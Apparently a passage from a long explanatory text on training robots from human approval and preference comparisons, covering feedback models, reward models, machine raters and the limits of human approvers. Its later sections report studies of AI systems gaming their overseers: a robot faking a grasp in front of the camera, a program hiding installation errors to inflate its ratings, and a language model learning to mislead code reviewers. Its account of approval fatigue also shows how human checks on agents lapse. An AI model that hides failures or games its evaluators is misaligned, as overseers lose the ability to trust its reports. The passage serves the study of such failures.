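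The designer seldom knows these percentages, so the program must estimate them from the record. It starts with a guess at the best action in each state and works out which percentages would make the approver's recorded presses and silences most likely. It then uses these percentages to improve its guess, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing. This is a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

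Loftin's method assumes that people praise only the best action. He and colleagues point out that trainers are often unsure which action is best and praise anything close to it. In their model, the chance of praise falls with the distance between the action a and the action λ(s) that the trainer prefers:

chance of praise = μ × exp(−(a − λ(s))² ÷ 2σ²)

Here μ is the chance of praise for the preferred action and σ measures how tolerant the trainer is. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, an action one place away from the preferred one gets praise 55% of the time, and an action two places away gets it 12% of the time. A similar formula gives the chance of criticism, and silence accounts for the rest. He and colleagues tested the method with 40 people, who trained a virtual dog to choose among six places to catch a rat, and with people who taught a program their lighting preferences. They report that it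 did better than Loftin's method. But it needs actions that lie along a scale, such as speeds or brightness levels, and the tray robot's four directions do not lie along one.

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the learners that treated feedback as a message went further and compared whole policies. They began with 2,592 policies for the dog, made each one more or less likely after every piece of feedback, and chose the action with the most support. Some started with all policies equally likely. Others considered only the 398 that made sense if each tile had a fixed value. People had less success teaching this second group because these learners began by assuming that the path itself was the goal. The tray robot has too many policies to list, so its program would have to treat each state separately or work with a small set of candidate rules.

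Fading praise causes trouble here too. MacGlashan and colleagues note that both policy shaping and Loftin's method assume that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. For the approver in the table who mostly praises, two praises and three silences still leave odds of more than 5 to 1 that the hall is right. After two more silences, the odds are almost 3 to 1 against it, because the program treats the satisfied approver's silence as doubt.

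### Signs that show what an approver's feedback means

A designer can run a short trial to find out how an approver gives feedback. The trial needs about ten actions in specific states, some clearly right, some clearly wrong and some acceptable but not ideal. The approver judges each action early, halfway through and late in a training session, as the robot improves at the task.

| What the record shows | What the feedback probably means | What to do |
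|---|---|---|
| An action keeps its score while the robot improves | A full verdict on the action | Average the scores, as TAMER does |
| Praise shrinks for mastered actions, or a mediocre action gets praise early and criticism later | A comparison with the robot's usual behaviour | Use COACH, and don't average scores from different stages |
| Praise and criticism go to the right actions, but the size of the scores varies without a pattern | Evidence about the best action | Count the labels and estimate the approver's habits |
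| Every permitted step gets praise, even one away from the goal | A verdict on places | Ask separately whether a step is allowed and whether it is the best one |
| Presses come before the action, or concern an object the robot hasn't used | Guidance | Provide a separate button |

If an approver starts giving less praise, the designer should check that the approver isn't just tired. The designer can test this by having the robot make an obvious but harmless mistake late in the session. An approver who has been holding back praise will object at once, while a tired one may miss the mistake.

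The program should count silences separately after right and wrong actions. If the approver stays silent after 16 of 20 clearly right actions and 4 of 20 clearly wrong ones, silence is a sign of approval. If the two counts are about equal, the program should ignore silence.

A designer who needs full verdicts can also remove the history that people react to. Ho and colleagues did this by presenting each step as the work of a different dog, in random order. The tray robot's approver could likewise judge short clips in random order, each described as showing a different robot.

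The designer should do these checks for each approver separately. In the dog experiment, one large group rewarded a backward step along the path and the other punished it. An average of their answers would describe neither group, because the rewards and punishments would partly cancel out.

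## Predicting approval for actions nobody has judged

An approval model can take the place of the reward table, because it returns a number for every state and action, judged or not. TAMER, Deep TAMER and Nexi's averaging over similar situations all work this way. Training runs in a loop:

1. The approver judges a sample of actions.
2. The program fits the model, δ̂(s, a), to those judgements.
3. The robot trains on the model's output as if it came from the approver.
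4. The program picks out actions about which the model is unsure, or which the robot has only recently started to take. The approver judges these as well, and the program fits the model again.

The robot can practise for days using predicted approvals while the approver does something else, but if the predictions are wrong, it spends those days practising the wrong actions.

### How one feature fills thousands of entries

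If the tray robot had a slow and a fast version of each of its four moves, and its state included five yes/no facts, such as whether the tray is full and whether the floor ahead is wet, the table would have 160 × 32 × 8 = 40,960 entries. Judging them all at 5 seconds each would take about 57 hours.

The designer instead describes each entry by two features, "moving fast" and "moving fast with a full tray". Direction needs features of its own, which this example leaves out. The approver judges nine moves on a scale from −1 to +1, three of each kind:

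| Kind of move | Average score | Entries it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | +0.5 | 20,480 |
| Fast, tray not full | +0.8 | 10,240 |
| Fast, tray full | −0.9 | 10,240 |

Forty-five seconds of judging has filled the whole table. The robot now hurries back to the kitchen with an empty tray and slows down when it carries a full one.

The combination of speed and tray load has to be a separate feature. A simpler model might add one weight for "fast" to another for "tray full". If all four combinations are equally common in the sample, the best fit to the same scores is +0.93 for going slowly with an empty tray and +0.38 for going fast with an empty tray. The robot would return to the kitchen slowly, although the approver prefers it to hurry. A neural network can learn combinations without being given them as features, but only from examples that contain them.

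Suppose the approver would give −0.8 to a fast move onto a wet floor, even with an empty tray. Neither feature covers the floor, so if the three sampled moves with an empty tray were all on dry floor, the model predicts +0.8 for 5,120 entries that should be −0.8.

More judgements don't solve this, because the model predicts the same approval for all moves with identical features. If one in ten of the sampled fast moves is onto a wet floor, their average approval falls to +0.64. That is still higher than the +0.5 for going slowly, so the robot runs across the wet patch. If half are onto a wet floor, the average is 0 and the robot never hurries, even where the floor is dry.

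Asking the approver about moves on which several models disagree may not help either, because the models all lack the feature. The approver gave −0.8 to one move and +0.8 to others that have the same features in the model, which is evidence that a feature is missing. The designer should check for this in such cases before concluding that the approver was careless.

### From scored actions to compared clips

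The best-known approval model of this kind learns from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ruled out using a person's feedback directly as the reward, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to judge. They considered COACH infeasible for Atari games because it learns only while its trainer is giving feedback. In their method, the person judges less than 1% of the behaviour, and a learned reward function scores the rest.

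They also changed the question, asking the person to watch two clips of one to two seconds each and choose the better one, call them equally good, or say they can't tell. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In simulated robot tasks, comparisons also taught the model more than perfect scores computed from the true reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither form was consistently better.

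Comparing single frames would have been closer to judging single actions, but it took far more comparisons to get the same results. People needed a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true.

To learn from the answers, the program treats each one as a noisy sign of which clip has the higher total reward. Write r̂(s, a) for the predicted reward of one action, and R̂₁ and R̂₂ for its sums over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

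P(first preferred) = exp(R̂₁) ÷ [exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)]

If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. The program adjusts r̂ to make the recorded answers as likely as possible, which means minimising this loss over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ log P(the answer the person gave)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. The method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one mistake on an obvious pair could distort the model. If the sums differ by 10 and the person chooses the worse clip, the loss is about 3 with the assumption and 10 without it.

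The program fits three such models to different samples of the answers and averages their predictions. To choose its next questions, it compares the models' predictions on ten times as many pairs as it will show and keeps the pairs where those predictions differ most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which covered 30 to 60 minutes of behaviour and were made in less than an hour. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so the researchers judged success by watching. They gave the feedback themselves, whereas contractors judged most of the tests with a known reward. On eight standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. The Atari games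 took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

### What happens when the questions stop

Christiano and colleagues also collected all the comparisons at the start of training and then let the program continue without new ones. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the program keeps exploring and reaches situations it has had no feedback on. If the model's prediction for one of them is too high, the program learns to seek that situation out.

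Errors in an approval model matter more than their average size suggests when the robot picks the action with the highest predicted approval. If the model is wrong about one entry in a thousand, a robot that picks actions at random will rarely choose a wrong entry, but one that picks the highest prediction will favour the entries where the prediction is too high. Questions put to the approver early in training can't cover all of these entries, because an untrained tray robot that wobbles around the kitchen never shows the approver what racing through the hall looks like.

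However, the questions can become less frequent as training continues. Christiano and colleagues asked roughly half as many per hour once training had run twice as long.

### What a comparison of clips leaves out

Each answer covers every action in both clips. Suppose the tray robot takes four excellent steps and one onto a wet patch in the first clip, and five mediocre steps in the second. If the approver prefers the first clip, the formula raises the predicted approval for all five of its steps, including the one onto the wet patch. The robot needs other comparisons to distinguish that step from the ones around it, much as TAMER needed several presses.

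The formula also counts only the rewards inside the clip and ignores where the clip begins and ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends just before a bad crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape, which carries a small penalty. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

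Their alternative is to assume that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available, which they call its regret. Write V\*(s) for the expected return from state s if the robot does everything right, and Q\*(s, a) for the expected return if it takes action a first and then does everything right. Then:

regret of an action = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

The regret of a clip is the sum over its actions, and the clip with the lower regret is more likely to win:

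P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(regret of first − regret of second)]

When actions have predictable results, most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

regret of a clip = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

Suppose the tray robot stands five steps from a guest and gets −1 for every step until it reaches them, with future rewards counted in full. In one clip it takes two steps towards the guest, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the sum-of-rewards formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret formula gives the first clip a 98% chance.

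An action's regret, like an approval, takes all the action's later consequences into account. Under the formula, a preference between clips therefore depends on the sum of approvals for the actions in each clip, with each approval measured against the best action in that state.

To see which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a little for each cell of road. The researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people after removing those who had misunderstood the task. On answers held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typically giving the person's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%.

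That small difference mattered when there was little data. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula more often produced a van that drove nearly optimally. With 180 or more, both formulas always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the sum-of-rewards formula. Without that part, the formula produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

Regret is also harder for the approver to judge, because they have to recognise the best action. These participants had first practised driving the van and knew what everything cost. The program also has more to compute, since V\* changes whenever the predicted reward does. Knox and colleagues made the computation manageable by using an approximation and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features, but a robot with a camera seldom has such features.

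Regret also cannot explain why people in MacGlashan and colleagues' study praised the virtual dog's detour when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior, because regret does not depend on the learner's history.

### Comparing one action with another

A designer could cut each clip to a single action and ask people which action is better. But if the program assumes that people compare rewards, their answers don't fully determine what a robot that plans ahead needs to know. Knox and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these comparisons. The comparisons therefore fit a reward of +1 per step as well as one of −1. A robot trained with +1 avoids the guest forever, because reaching the guest would end the rewards. One-step comparisons don't determine the right discount factor either.

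A myopic robot avoids both problems. It only compares actions within one state, so adding the same constant to all their approval values doesn't change its choice, and it has no discount factor that could be set incorrectly.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program is built to assume they judge by sums of reward. The program then learns the optimal advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all the others. A myopic robot can use these numbers directly. A robot that adds them up is more vulnerable to errors, because a prediction of +0.01 where the right number is 0 can create a loop worth repeating, as praise did in the corridor.

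Starting both clips in the same state can also simplify the approver's job. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that V\*(start) cancels out in that case. The approver then only has to consider what happens in each clip and where it leaves the robot. For the tray robot, the designer can show two short clips that begin at the same kitchen door.

### How robots learn now

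Most robot-training projects in 2025 and 2026 start with a vision-language-action model, and few start with approvals. The model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. People first demonstrate the task, usually by remote control, and the network imitates them. The robot then practises while people correct it or record whether it succeeded.

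The robotics company Physical Intelligence calls its version of this method Recap. It trains the robot on demonstrations, then on an expert's corrections, and then on the robot's own attempts. The company says that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

*π∗0.6* (2025) describes training the model alongside a second network, called a value function, which estimates how well things are going. The program uses these estimates to compute each action's advantage, then reduces it to a yes-or-no label. The model receives this label as an extra input during training, so it learns to distinguish better actions from worse ones. When the robot works, the program sets the label to "yes" to get the better kind. The label approves or rejects a single action, as a human judge would, but it is computed from the value function's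 estimates. People supply only the demonstrations, corrections and results from which that network learns.

Amin (2026) reports that the robots folded varied laundry in real homes for hours, assembled boxes in a factory and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. That could be a drop from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, so it is little help in judging whether a robot needs supervision. More data at the start also reduces the human work later. Physical Intelligence reports that when it added recordings from Weave, a partner, to the initial training of a related model, people had to intervene half as often per load of laundry.

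Success labels alone can greatly improve a robot's policy on short tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) improved the policy of a WidowX, a small robot arm, on two tasks that were not in its earlier training. After each attempt, a person gave a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The new training lasted 6,000 steps per task and each attempt took at most 70 steps, so the person gave at least 86 labels per task. The success rate rose from 5% to 75% for putting a toy monkey on a towel and from 10% to 90% for opening a drawer. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

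A longer task brings back the problem of credit assignment. The tray robot would have to spill tea many times to learn which of 30 steps caused the spills.

*BEE* (2026) stays closer to single actions. It addresses tasks in which an error of a few millimetres at the wrong moment ruins all the earlier steps. A person corrects the robot's proposed movements, and a correction model learns to predict the person's correction to any proposal and how consistent the corrections are in each direction. If people always lower the hand by the same amount but vary in how far they move it sideways, the robot keeps close to their height and chooses its own sideways position. BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions on all three of its real-world tasks.

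A correction gives more information than an approval because it rejects one action and supplies a better one. But it is harder to give, since the person has to be able to control the robot.

*JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes even closer to an approval model in the original sense. It leaves the robot's main network unchanged and trains a small one, with about 80,000 adjustable numbers, to score each action the main network proposes. The scores are based on whichever evidence is available: which proposals succeeded when carried out, how an expert corrected them, or how close they were to a demonstration. The robot can then pick the proposal with the best score or adjust a movement slightly to raise its score. On five benchmarks, this raised success rates by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, a modest gain for a method that needs separate training for each benchmark.

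None of these systems has a person score one action after another. A possible exception elsewhere is *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), which describes a program that turns a person's neural responses into frequent rewards for a simulated Kinova arm moving objects around obstacles. The arm did much better with these rewards than with a reward only at the end, and about as well as with a detailed hand-written reward. The person still has to watch the arm but doesn't have to press anything.

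### When a machine gives the approval

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, can compare clips in place of a person. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Gemini compared pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm, with only a written description of the task to guide it. It made 10,000 comparisons in about ten hours, or about 3.6 seconds each, which is about as fast as Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

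This method does not use a reward model. Its training rule has nearly the same form as Christiano and colleagues' formula, but an action's score is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. Each comparison therefore makes the actions in the better clip more likely. Across four tasks, policies trained on Gemini's comparisons succeeded 70% of the time. Policies that simply imitated the same recordings, about half of which were failures, succeeded 52% of the time, and those trained on a perfect judge's comparisons succeeded 78% of the time. Gemini's answers produced about two thirds of the improvement that a perfect judge's did.

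The average hides large differences between tasks. Gemini did as well as the perfect judge at sliding a plate, but at sweeping a puck into a hole it reached only 66%, compared with 84% for the perfect judge. Gemini saw only the first, middle and last picture of each clip, so if the tray robot spilled tea between pictures and the spill was out of view by the next one, it would not count against the robot.

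Machines also make different kinds of mistakes from people. Christiano and colleagues could assume that 10% of human answers were random. In their work on ratings, Luu and colleagues tried a similar assumption for Gemini and found it ineffective, probably because nobody knows what share of a model's ratings are wrong. They switched to a loss that limits the influence of any one rating. This helps with scattered errors, but if the model overrates every run in which the gripper hides the object, the reward function will learn to overrate those runs too.

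### How well machine ratings agree with people's

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model rated the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and its error is the average distance between its ratings and the correct ones. For most recordings, other models had proposed the correct rating and a person had confirmed it. For a thousand recordings from RoboArena, a collection of real robot tests, the people who had run the tests provided the correct rating.

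| Model | Average error, all recordings | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

If all five ratings were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The better models clearly beat that overall, but they are often off by a whole level, the difference between "perfect" and "nearly". The RoboArena column is the better measure of agreement with people, and there Gemini 3 Pro does no better than always answering 3 would if the ratings were evenly spread. The true disagreement may be larger, because the researchers discarded every recording whose rating the person didn't confirm, and those probably include the doubtful cases. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer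 ones may do better.

A model's overall error is a poor guide to its error on a particular robot. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained for this purpose, came first overall but had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

They also showed that such a model can be less accurate when its training data lacks failures. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained a smaller model without these artificial failures, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The error hardly changed on RoboArena, which had supplied real failures for training, so testing only on that kind of robot would not have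 revealed the problem.

These differences affect what the robot learns. When Lee and colleagues trained the WidowX arm on a person's ratings, it placed the monkey in 75% of trials and opened the drawer in 90%. With RoboReward 8B's ratings, the figures were 50% and 80%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's, they were 10% and 45%, so the training barely helped with the monkey. Twenty trials are too few to be sure of the difference between 50% and 75%, but more accurate reward models also led to better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83.

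A rating of the final result also differs from an approval of each action. Under this scale, a tray robot that ran across a wet floor and happened not to fall would get a 5. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by rating single pictures taken during the task. Its model estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The labels are based on elapsed time, so a picture taken 70% of the way through a successful recording is labeled 0.7.

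Specialised training reduced this model's average error from 0.38 to 0.30. Always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.27, if the test pictures are spread evenly over the recordings, as the training pictures were. The ratings still carried some information, because robots that used them improved on plain imitation in all four real-world tasks. However, the error measures how closely the ratings match elapsed time rather than a person's judgment. If a tray robot waits ten seconds at a door, its label keeps rising even though it makes no progress.

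A designer who uses machine ratings should therefore have a person rate a sample of the robot's own recordings, including failures, without seeing the machine's ratings. Cases where the machine gives a 4 or 5 and the person gives a 1 or 2 matter more than the average difference, because the robot will learn to repeat those actions. The person has to keep rating new samples during training, because the robot's behaviour will move towards whatever the machine overrates.

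## Testing whether approvals match what the user wants

Checking an approval model's ratings against a person's works only if the person's ratings are right. An approver may approve a bad action because they can't see what the robot did or foresee the consequences, because they are tired, or because their goals differ from the user's. An accurate approval model then reproduces the mistake, and the robot learns it. Each cause shows up differently in the record and calls for a different remedy.

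### What the approver can't see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged it on video. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. After someone noticed this particular problem, the researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. The tray robot's approver would have a similar difficulty with a camera at table height, which shows the cups but not whether they contain tea.

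*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses cases where a person judges a run after seeing only part of it. In the paper's model, the person forms a belief about the rest and judges the run by its average value under that belief. If the same events always look the same to the person, a program trained on these judgements in the usual way learns the policy that looks best to the person.

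In one example, a program installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The person sees only the log. The driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The program can also suppress error messages to hide a failure, which then subtracts 6 instead of 5. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the person thinks it equally likely that the program stopped there or that it hid a failure, and so values the outcome at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2.

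| After installing the driver, the program | True average value | Value as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

The program learns to hide errors, although the person would rather see them. Honest logging looks better only if the person's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure, is above this threshold, where r is the extra penalty for hiding one:

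threshold = 5 ÷ (5 + r)

Here r is 1, so the person has to be more than 83% sure that a short log hides a failure.

Strong suspicion can cause a different problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But if the person is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 to them. The program therefore tries the installation and logs any error, because the person rates a logged failure above a short log. This policy is worth −2.5 on average.

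The first problem, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, is that the program makes people overestimate its results. The second, which they call overjustification, is that the program gives up real value to stop people from underestimating its results. They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if training selects a policy that only looks best and the truly best policies look worse. The tray robot would show deceptive inflation if it carried tea behind the sofa, where the camera can't see spills. It would show overjustification if it let the tea go cold by stopping in every doorway to show the camera that the cups are upright.

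Judging actions instead of results removes part of the problem. An approver who reads the installation command before it runs can reject it for suppressing errors, whatever the log would have shown, but only if they understand the part of the command that does this.

To test for this cause, the designer can show the approver a sample of actions again with a second camera view and count the verdicts that change. If most of the changes occur in one part of the flat, the designer can add a camera there. Where full views are hard to get, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on them with many based on partial views. They also suggest letting the approver question the program about what the approver can't see, though getting reliable answers this way is an unsolved problem.

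### Working out what the approver believed

If the approver can't have a better view, the program can still match each score to what the approver thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the theory. It describes a run by how strongly the run shows each feature the approver cares about, and the approver's belief by how strongly each feature seems to be present.

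Suppose an approver values a delivery at 1 and a spill at −3, and scores three clips of the tray robot:

| Clip | What happened | What the approver believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivery, with a spill in view | Delivery and spill | −2 |
| B | Delivery, with a spill out of view | Delivery | +1 |
| C | Delivery | Delivery | +1 |

A delivery with a spill was scored −2 once and +1 once. A program that matches the scores to what happened averages these to −0.5 and calculates the value of a spill as only −1.5. A program that matches the scores to what the approver believed happened gets the right values, 1 for a delivery and −3 for a spill.

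But the belief model can't make up for missing evidence. Without clip A, the first program assigns no penalty to spills, and the second can't determine the penalty because any value fits clips B and C. Lang and Forré give an example in which a person reviews pieces of code and misses the only security flaw. A reward function that favours security flaws then fits the feedback as well as the correct one does. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the person notices resolves the ambiguity, even though the person is still wrong about the other piece. In general, the feedback is sufficient if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that the person believed they saw.

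Lang and colleagues tested a belief model with a simulated person in four settings where the usual method learned a bad policy. The belief model restored the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example with the values in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program suppresses errors, so the person's choices can't show that they value the two differently.

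The program also needs information about what the person believes. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, as long as the feedback would otherwise determine those values. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to estimate the features and beliefs, but their paper is purely theoretical. A simpler method for the tray robot is to ask the approver, before they score a clip, what the robot did. If they answer "served the tea" when the tea spilled, the program should treat the score as a rating of serving tea. The designer also has to include some clips with spills in full view.

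### What the approver can't foresee

A mediocre chess player can see the whole board and still misjudge moves. If such a player is the approver, they might approve the capture of an undefended pawn, although it loses a bishop four moves later, and reject a queen sacrifice that would win the game. A robot trained on their approval makes the moves they think are good, even if it could have found better ones.

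Paul Christiano, first author on the clip-comparison study, accepts that approval-trained robots have this limit, but he replies that the approver can have help. The robot should predict how the person would rate an action after thinking about it at length, and with enough help the person only has to be slightly more capable than the robot. Both can start out simple and improve together.

The reply clearly works in chess, because an approver with a chess program can foresee more than any unaided player. But the tray robot's approver has no comparable tool, and simulated runs in the flat become unreliable after a few steps.

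In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students with Python experience judged whether programs written by a language model were correct. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers then trained the model with a reward that imitated this kind of checking. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

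The students approved 29.6% of the incorrect programs before this training and 47.9% afterwards. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, although the model had never seen them. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing.

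This doesn't refute Christiano, because the students had weak assistance and the training reward was modeled on their way of checking. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing every test, it misled people far less often. The experiment shows that assistance has to catch errors that the training hasn't selected for. Wen and colleagues list stronger aids, such as criticism from another model or a debate between models, but note that most studies of these aids don't test them on misleading errors.

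Suppose the tray robot's approver misses 40% of harmful actions, and a helper catches 70% of those. Together they still miss 12% of harmful actions, and further training will favour those actions. If the helper learned from the same approver's judgements, it probably shares some of the approver's blind spots and will catch fewer than 70%.

An approver who foresees every consequence can also mislead the robot by choosing the wrong scale. Christiano's example is a bridge that might collapse. In the tray robot's version, the robot is 99% sure that the kitchen floor is dry, and the approver knows whether it is. If the approver always gives 1 to the best route and 0 to the others, the robot predicts 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it crosses. A careful approver might give the detour 0.8 in either case and give crossing a wet floor a score of −P. The robot then takes the detour if:

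0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P < 0.8

This holds when P is more than 19, so the approver has to express how bad an accident would be as well as which route is best.

To find failures of foresight, the designer can compare the results of approved and rejected actions in the same state, averaged over many runs so that one lucky trip counts for little. If the approved action does worse, the approver is misjudging its consequences. The most direct remedy is to show the approver those results, for example that 6 of the last 40 trips through the hall ended in a spill, so that they don't have to guess.

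### Tired and hurried approvers

The most detailed recent data on tired approvers comes from software agents that ask permission before running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's agent for writing software, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

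According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The difference suggests that users read plans more carefully than permission requests, but doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and people can reject a plan because they want something else.

Anthropic also reports a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

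The company published these figures to support replacing manual approval with that check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click, so tiredness may explain only part of the decline. Even so, 83% of the testers missed an obvious danger early on, which is too many to blame on long sessions.

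Other studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do.

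These habits matter for training because a learning program treats each approval as a sign of what the person likes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. Interruptions may be better evidence of what the person wants. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have apparently shifted their attention to moments when something goes wrong.

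At 5 seconds per judgement, the tray robot's approver reaches 50 judgements in just over four minutes. The approver's attention may last longer than a programmer's, because judging is the approver's only job, while a programmer has to interrupt other work to answer a request. The designer can measure how long it lasts by mixing in plainly bad actions, such as tipping the tray over a guest, and checking whether the approver rejects them.

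Suppose each session contains 20 planted bad actions, and the designer sets aside the session's approvals if the approver accepts three or more of them. An attentive approver who misses 5% of bad actions fails this check about 8% of the time, while one who misses 30% fails it about 96% of the time. The program must not train on the answers to the planted actions as if they were ordinary judgements, because those actions are there to test the approver.

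Asking fewer questions also helps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this for software agents. One is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed area where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that this reduced requests by 84%. Another is to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The paper also notes that most requests show only a raw one-line command, which gives the user very little information. The tray robot's approver could judge a route drawn on a floor plan, with wet patches and people marked.

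Users can also set standing rules, such as "never carry hot drinks past the child". But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes earlier findings that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Narrow rules limit this risk. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a test system attached a specific boundary to every "Always Allow" approval, so one careless click couldn't approve everything a tool might do.

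### When the approver is not the user

A contractor who sees everything, foresees everything and stays alert can still approve actions that the user doesn't want. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Similarly, a contractor might approve of the tray robot clearing the cups away because this is tidy and harmless, even though the user hasn't finished their tea.

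To check for this, the approver and the user should judge the same actions separately. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each approve 80% of actions, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

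The designer also needs to know what they disagree about. Lang and Forré show how few judgements this can take if the designer knows which features matter. In their example, a child called Alice scores four stories that differ in four features:

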